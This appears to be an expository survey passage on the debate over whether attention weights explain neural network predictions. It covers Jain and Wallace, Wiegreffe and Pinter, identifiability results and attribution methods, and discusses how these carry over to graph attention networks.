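Another option is to design a network so that its output is a plain sum of separate contributions. Kumar, Bjorgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Courant*, do this in a model that predicts flows on engineering meshes. An encoder uses attention to compress the mesh data into a much smaller number of vectors, called tokens, each tied to a position in space. For flows that change over time, a processor then lets the tokens exchange information through further attention layers. To predict the flow at a point $x$, the decoder takes an attention-weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors and applies only linear steps afterwards. The prediction therefore splits exactly:

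$$\hat u(x) = u_0 + \sum_k \delta_k(x)$$

Here $\delta_k(x)$ is the contribution of token $k$, including its value vector, and $u_0$ is a constant. This avoids the mistake in the two-node example, where a node with a large attention weight made a small contribution.

For air flowing past a cylinder, the largest contributions covered compact, separate regions around the cylinder and in its wake. Maps of the decoder's attention weights showed some tokens moving downstream with the vortices and another staying at the cylinder's surface. In a pump and a branched pipe, the contributions were more spread out. Kumar and colleagues describe this evidence as mainly qualitative and visual.

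The split gives the exact contribution of each token, but not of each input. A token tied to a position near the cylinder can hold information from anywhere in the mesh, because the encoder and processor have already mixed the data. If that token supplies 90% of the predicted velocity at a nearby point, the map looks local even when the token's state depends mostly on the air entering at the far end. To detect that dependence, one would have to compute the derivatives of the tokens with respect to the inputs or run the model with a different inflow.

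## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction

The dispute over attention weights became prominent in 2019 with text classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a film review is positive. In a typical classifier of that time, an encoder computed a state for each word. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, so each word's state can hold information from every other word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states, and a final layer turned this average into a prediction. Researchers often shaded the words by attention weight and treated the darkest ones as the reason for the prediction.

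### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both claims on models that classify texts, answer questions about them, or judge whether one sentence follows from another.

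For the first claim, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, which is the change in the prediction when that word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order.

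With a BiLSTM, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and the average between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Attention agreed much better with gradients in a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, where $\tau$ ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Part of this contrast arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they took the gradients, which removes the score route from the derivative in the previous section. If the encoder processes each word separately, a word's gradient is then its attention weight multiplied by the derivative of its value, so some agreement between gradients and attention is built in. With a BiLSTM, each word also affects the states of the other words, so its gradient depends on many attention weights. Leave-one-out lets the attention weights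 change and gave similar results for the BiLSTM, so fixing the weights doesn't explain its low correlations. Jain and Wallace suspect that the encoder causes them. Each state it produces mixes information from many words, but the map shows that state's attention weight on a single word.

### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second claim, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Different weights that highlighted "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006.

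For each text, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that do not overlap. For many texts, the difference came close to the maximum. The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When a summary showed that the patient had diabetes, a few words seemed to determine the prediction, and moving attention away from them changed it.

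In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the narrower question of whether attention weights rank the states by importance, regardless of where the information in those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and checked whether the predicted class changed. The tasks were classifying questions by topic and predicting review ratings, and each had five or ten classes.

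In networks whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, one study compared removing the sentence with the largest weight with removing a random one. In 8% to 12% of documents, only removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision, and in 1% to 3% only the random removal did. The largest weight is therefore better than a random choice at finding a sentence that affects the decision. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision.

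They also removed states one at a time, in order of importance, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking the states by the gradient with respect to their attention weights often took fewer removals than ranking them by the weights themselves. In every network with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did.

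The encoder made a large difference here too. When attention covered single words, the decisions of networks with recurrent encoders often stayed the same until most of the weights had been removed. Decisions changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

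A short calculation shows why the encoder matters. If the layer's output is $o=\sum_k \alpha_k v_k$, removing state $j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

$$o' - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

The change is small if the weight is small or if the value $v_j$ is close to the current output. A recurrent encoder can spread the same signal to every state, which makes all the values similar. Removing, shuffling or replacing the weights then has little effect. The same would happen in a deep graph network if over-smoothing had made its node states nearly identical.

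### Training a network to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument based on replacing the weights, because Jain and Wallace bypassed the trained part of the network that computes them. They chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that such weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

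Wiegreffe and Pinter add that alternative attention weights are bound to exist when the prediction is a single number. The average film review in the data has 179 words, each with its own weight. The weights have to sum to one and give the same prediction, and these two constraints leave 177 independent directions in which they can change.

They propose four tests, which they ran on BiLSTM networks with two possible answers:

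- **Equal weights.** They trained the network with all attention weights equal. On two news datasets, this lowered the accuracy score by less than 0.01, so they dropped these datasets, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- **Random seeds.** They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes it varied greatly, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.
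- **A trained adversary.** They trained a whole new network to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words.
- **Frozen weights.** They trained a simple network that processes each word on its own and gave it attention weights from another network. If the weights pick out informative words, the simple network should do well.

The adversary minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

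where $\hat y$ stands for predictions, $\alpha$ for attention weights, $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original network. TVD and KL measure how far apart the predictions and the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace constructed, the adversary's weights come from one set of parameters that has to work for every text.

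The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. All the adversaries in the table use $\lambda=0.001$.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
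| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, original network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

These adversaries' weights differed from the original weights by 0.58 to 0.65 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. On three of the four tasks, the adversaries were nearly as accurate as the original network. On the diabetes task, a milder adversary, whose weights differed by 0.41, matched the original score. So networks that attend to very different words can make almost the same predictions, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. But for a given change in the predictions, the weights could usually change less than when Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text.

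The simple network performed poorly with the adversary's weights, except on the anaemia dataset. On both film datasets, it did worse with them than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about how words relate to predictions.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the frozen-weight test measures whether the highlighted words are informative on their own, not whether the original network relies on them. The adversary's BiLSTM could copy information about "waste" into the state of "was" and then attend to "was". The weights would correctly show which state the adversary uses but would be useless to a network that sees each word separately.

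### Senses of "explain"

The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction.

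Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports experiments on how well attention maps help people understand a model, and concludes that attention cannot serve as an explanation. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, such experiments are evidence about whether the maps are useful to readers, but not about whether they are faithful.

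The dispute is also about whether a faithful explanation must be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace's argument from replaced weights assumes that it must, while Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. In the earlier case, nodes 2 and 7 carry the same warning and either is enough, so pointing to either node adequately explains the prediction. But one such explanation is not enough to support a claim about range, because node 2 suggests a distance of one hop and node 7 suggests six. Jain and Wallace would want the map to highlight both nodes.

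Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently. They connect Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary with the first assumption and Jain and Wallace's replaced weights with the second.

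The first assumption fails in the earlier copying task, where a network that copies node 2 and one that copies node 7 can make identical predictions. An adversary with unusual attention weights therefore doesn't prove that the original network's weights are unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to classifying explanation methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They call for measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

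### When the output does not determine the weights

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that attention weights need not be unique even if one looks at the full output of an attention head instead of the final prediction. Suppose a head attends to $n$ words and its value vectors have $d_v$ numbers each. Changing the weights by amounts $\delta_j$ leaves the output unchanged, and keeps the sum of the weights at one, if

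$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

These are $d_v+1$ equations with $n$ unknowns, so there are at least $n-d_v-1$ independent ways to change the weights. All softmax weights are positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 179 tokens leaves at least 114 independent ways to change the weights, compared with 177 when only a single number has to be preserved.

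The attention distance can change a lot while the output stays the same. Suppose node 1 of the path attends to nodes 2, 6 and 7, whose scalar values are 1, 0 and 2. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the output is 1 and the attention distance is 1.45 hops. With weights of 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the output is still 1, but the distance is 5.05 hops.

Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In the example, both sets of weights become 0.2, 0 and 0.4. They no longer sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution. In BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer.

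The proof is limited as an argument against attention maps because the network computes its weights from queries and keys, which may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues' analysis leaves out this step, and finds that the size of the key vectors also affects whether the weights are unique.

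The other limit is that two sets of weights can give the same output on one input but different outputs when that input changes. If node 2's value rises by 1 while the weights stay fixed, the output rises by 0.9 with the first set of weights and by 0.1 with the second. Effective attention does not show this difference in how the output depends on node 2.

Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to measure how much BERT mixes its inputs. A typical token accounted for 30.6% of the influence on the state at its own position after the first layer, but only 10.7% after the last. Attention in later layers therefore compares mixtures of tokens. Most of the influence still came from nearby tokens, although every layer can attend to the whole text.

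### The case for attribution methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should repair attention maps when other methods already score the inputs. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to tell a developer which inputs mattered most to a prediction. Gradients and similar methods cover the whole calculation from input to output, whereas an attention layer's weights describe one step of it. A gradient needs only one extra backward pass. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

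Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare the methods mathematically for a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear final layer. The gradient has the two terms given in the previous section, for the value and for the score, each multiplied by the final layer's weights. They also derive what LIME computes when it replaces random words with a blank token. For long texts without repeated words and a single head, LIME's score for word $j$ is approximately

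$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac32\, w\,\big(\alpha_j v_j - \alpha'_j v'_j\big)$$

where $w$ holds the final layer's weights, and $\alpha'_j$ and $v'_j$ are the attention weight and value of a blank token in the same position. If the final layer ignores a word's value, so that $w v_j=0$, the word's own attention weight drops out of the formula, however large it is. LIME's scores and some gradient-based scores can also be negative, which distinguishes words that count against the prediction from words that support it. Attention weights cannot do this.

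Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than attention weights. Their formulas cover a single layer without ReLU or similar functions, and they warn that approximation errors could accumulate in deeper networks.

The main objection to this comparison is that it treats gradients as the standard, although gradients can also fail, for example through saturation. A low correlation between two imperfect measures does not show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace say they do not regard gradients as the ground truth, and Bastings and Filippova agree that attribution methods can be unreliable. According to Lopardo and colleagues, *Order in the Court* (2021) concluded that agreement between methods should not count as a test unless the right answer is known.

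Methods that pass the same test are not necessarily interchangeable. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes, some of which use graph encoders. Altering the node that the gradient ranked highest changed the network's decision in about half of the steps. Two other attribution methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, did almost exactly as well, but the three methods disagreed about which family of inputs mattered most.

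Serrano and Smith's removal test gives better support for preferring gradients because it measures what the network does. However, it covers only gradients with respect to attention weights, not the input gradients in a distance map.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still describe the question as open. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) mentions the continuing debate and seeks to build attention into established attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that very different attention weights can give nearly the same predictions, and describes attention as one possible explanatory hypothesis. It names rollout and a form of relevance propagation adapted to transformers as the standard methods.

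Other methods multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) criticises one of these methods, which then multiplies the results across layers, as rollout does with plain weights. Each weight times its gradient is a contribution to the output, in the output's units. If the output is a length in metres, multiplying the results from two layers gives square metres, which is not a contribution to a length.

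Researchers who study circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task in a trained network, treat attention as one part of a mechanism. The weights show which states a head reads from. The head's value vectors and output matrix determine what it passes on, and later layers determine whether that has any effect. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers have to test by switching off or otherwise altering heads.

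*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in language models told not to use a certain word. When a model failed, it put an average of 1.1% of its attention on the forbidden word in the instruction, compared with 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. Average attention at the step measured therefore does not explain why the model sometimes obeys and sometimes fails. But these figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a single head that makes the difference.

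### What carries over to graphs

The 2019 experiments all used text, and those of Jain and Wallace and of Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly concern BiLSTMs, so their correlations and F1 scores are weak evidence about graph networks. The algebra still applies to graph networks, with the number of attended nodes replacing the length of the text.

In a graph attention network, a node attends only to itself and its neighbours, of which a typical node on Cora has about four. If the value vectors have eight numbers each, Brunner and colleagues' result does not guarantee that other weights would give the same output. Such weights still exist if two neighbours have identical states, because weight can then move from one to the other without changing the output. In a graph transformer, each node of Cora attends to all 2,708 nodes. With value vectors of 64 numbers, there are at least 2,643 independent ways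 to change the weights without changing the output.

Edges also limit how far alternative weights can shift a distance map. In one layer of a graph attention network, the attention distance is always between zero and one hop. A graph transformer has no such limit, as the example with nodes 2, 6 and 7 shows.

The mixing problem also applies to graphs, but message passing limits how far information can travel. After three message-passing layers, the information in a node's state can come from at most three hops away, so an attention weight on that state locates the source to within three hops. Serrano and Smith's convolutional encoders have a similar limit. If an earlier layer used global attention, the information could have come from anywhere in the graph, as it could from anywhere in the input of a BiLSTM.

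The equal-weights test is easy to run on a graph attention network, which averages over neighbours when the weights are equal. The test is worth running first because Knyazev and colleagues found that attention often adds little accuracy. It shows whether the learned weights matter, but it doesn't measure how far away the network draws information from, because plain averaging can also bring in information from distant nodes.

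A trained adversary would test range more directly. This would be a second graph transformer, trained to match the first one's predictions while making its attention distance as different as possible. One could then compare the gradient ranges of the two networks. If they were nearly the same, attention distance would be a poor guide to how much these networks rely on distant inputs. If they differed along with attention distance, the two networks would probably rely on inputs at different distances, and the predictions alone could not show which distance the task requires.
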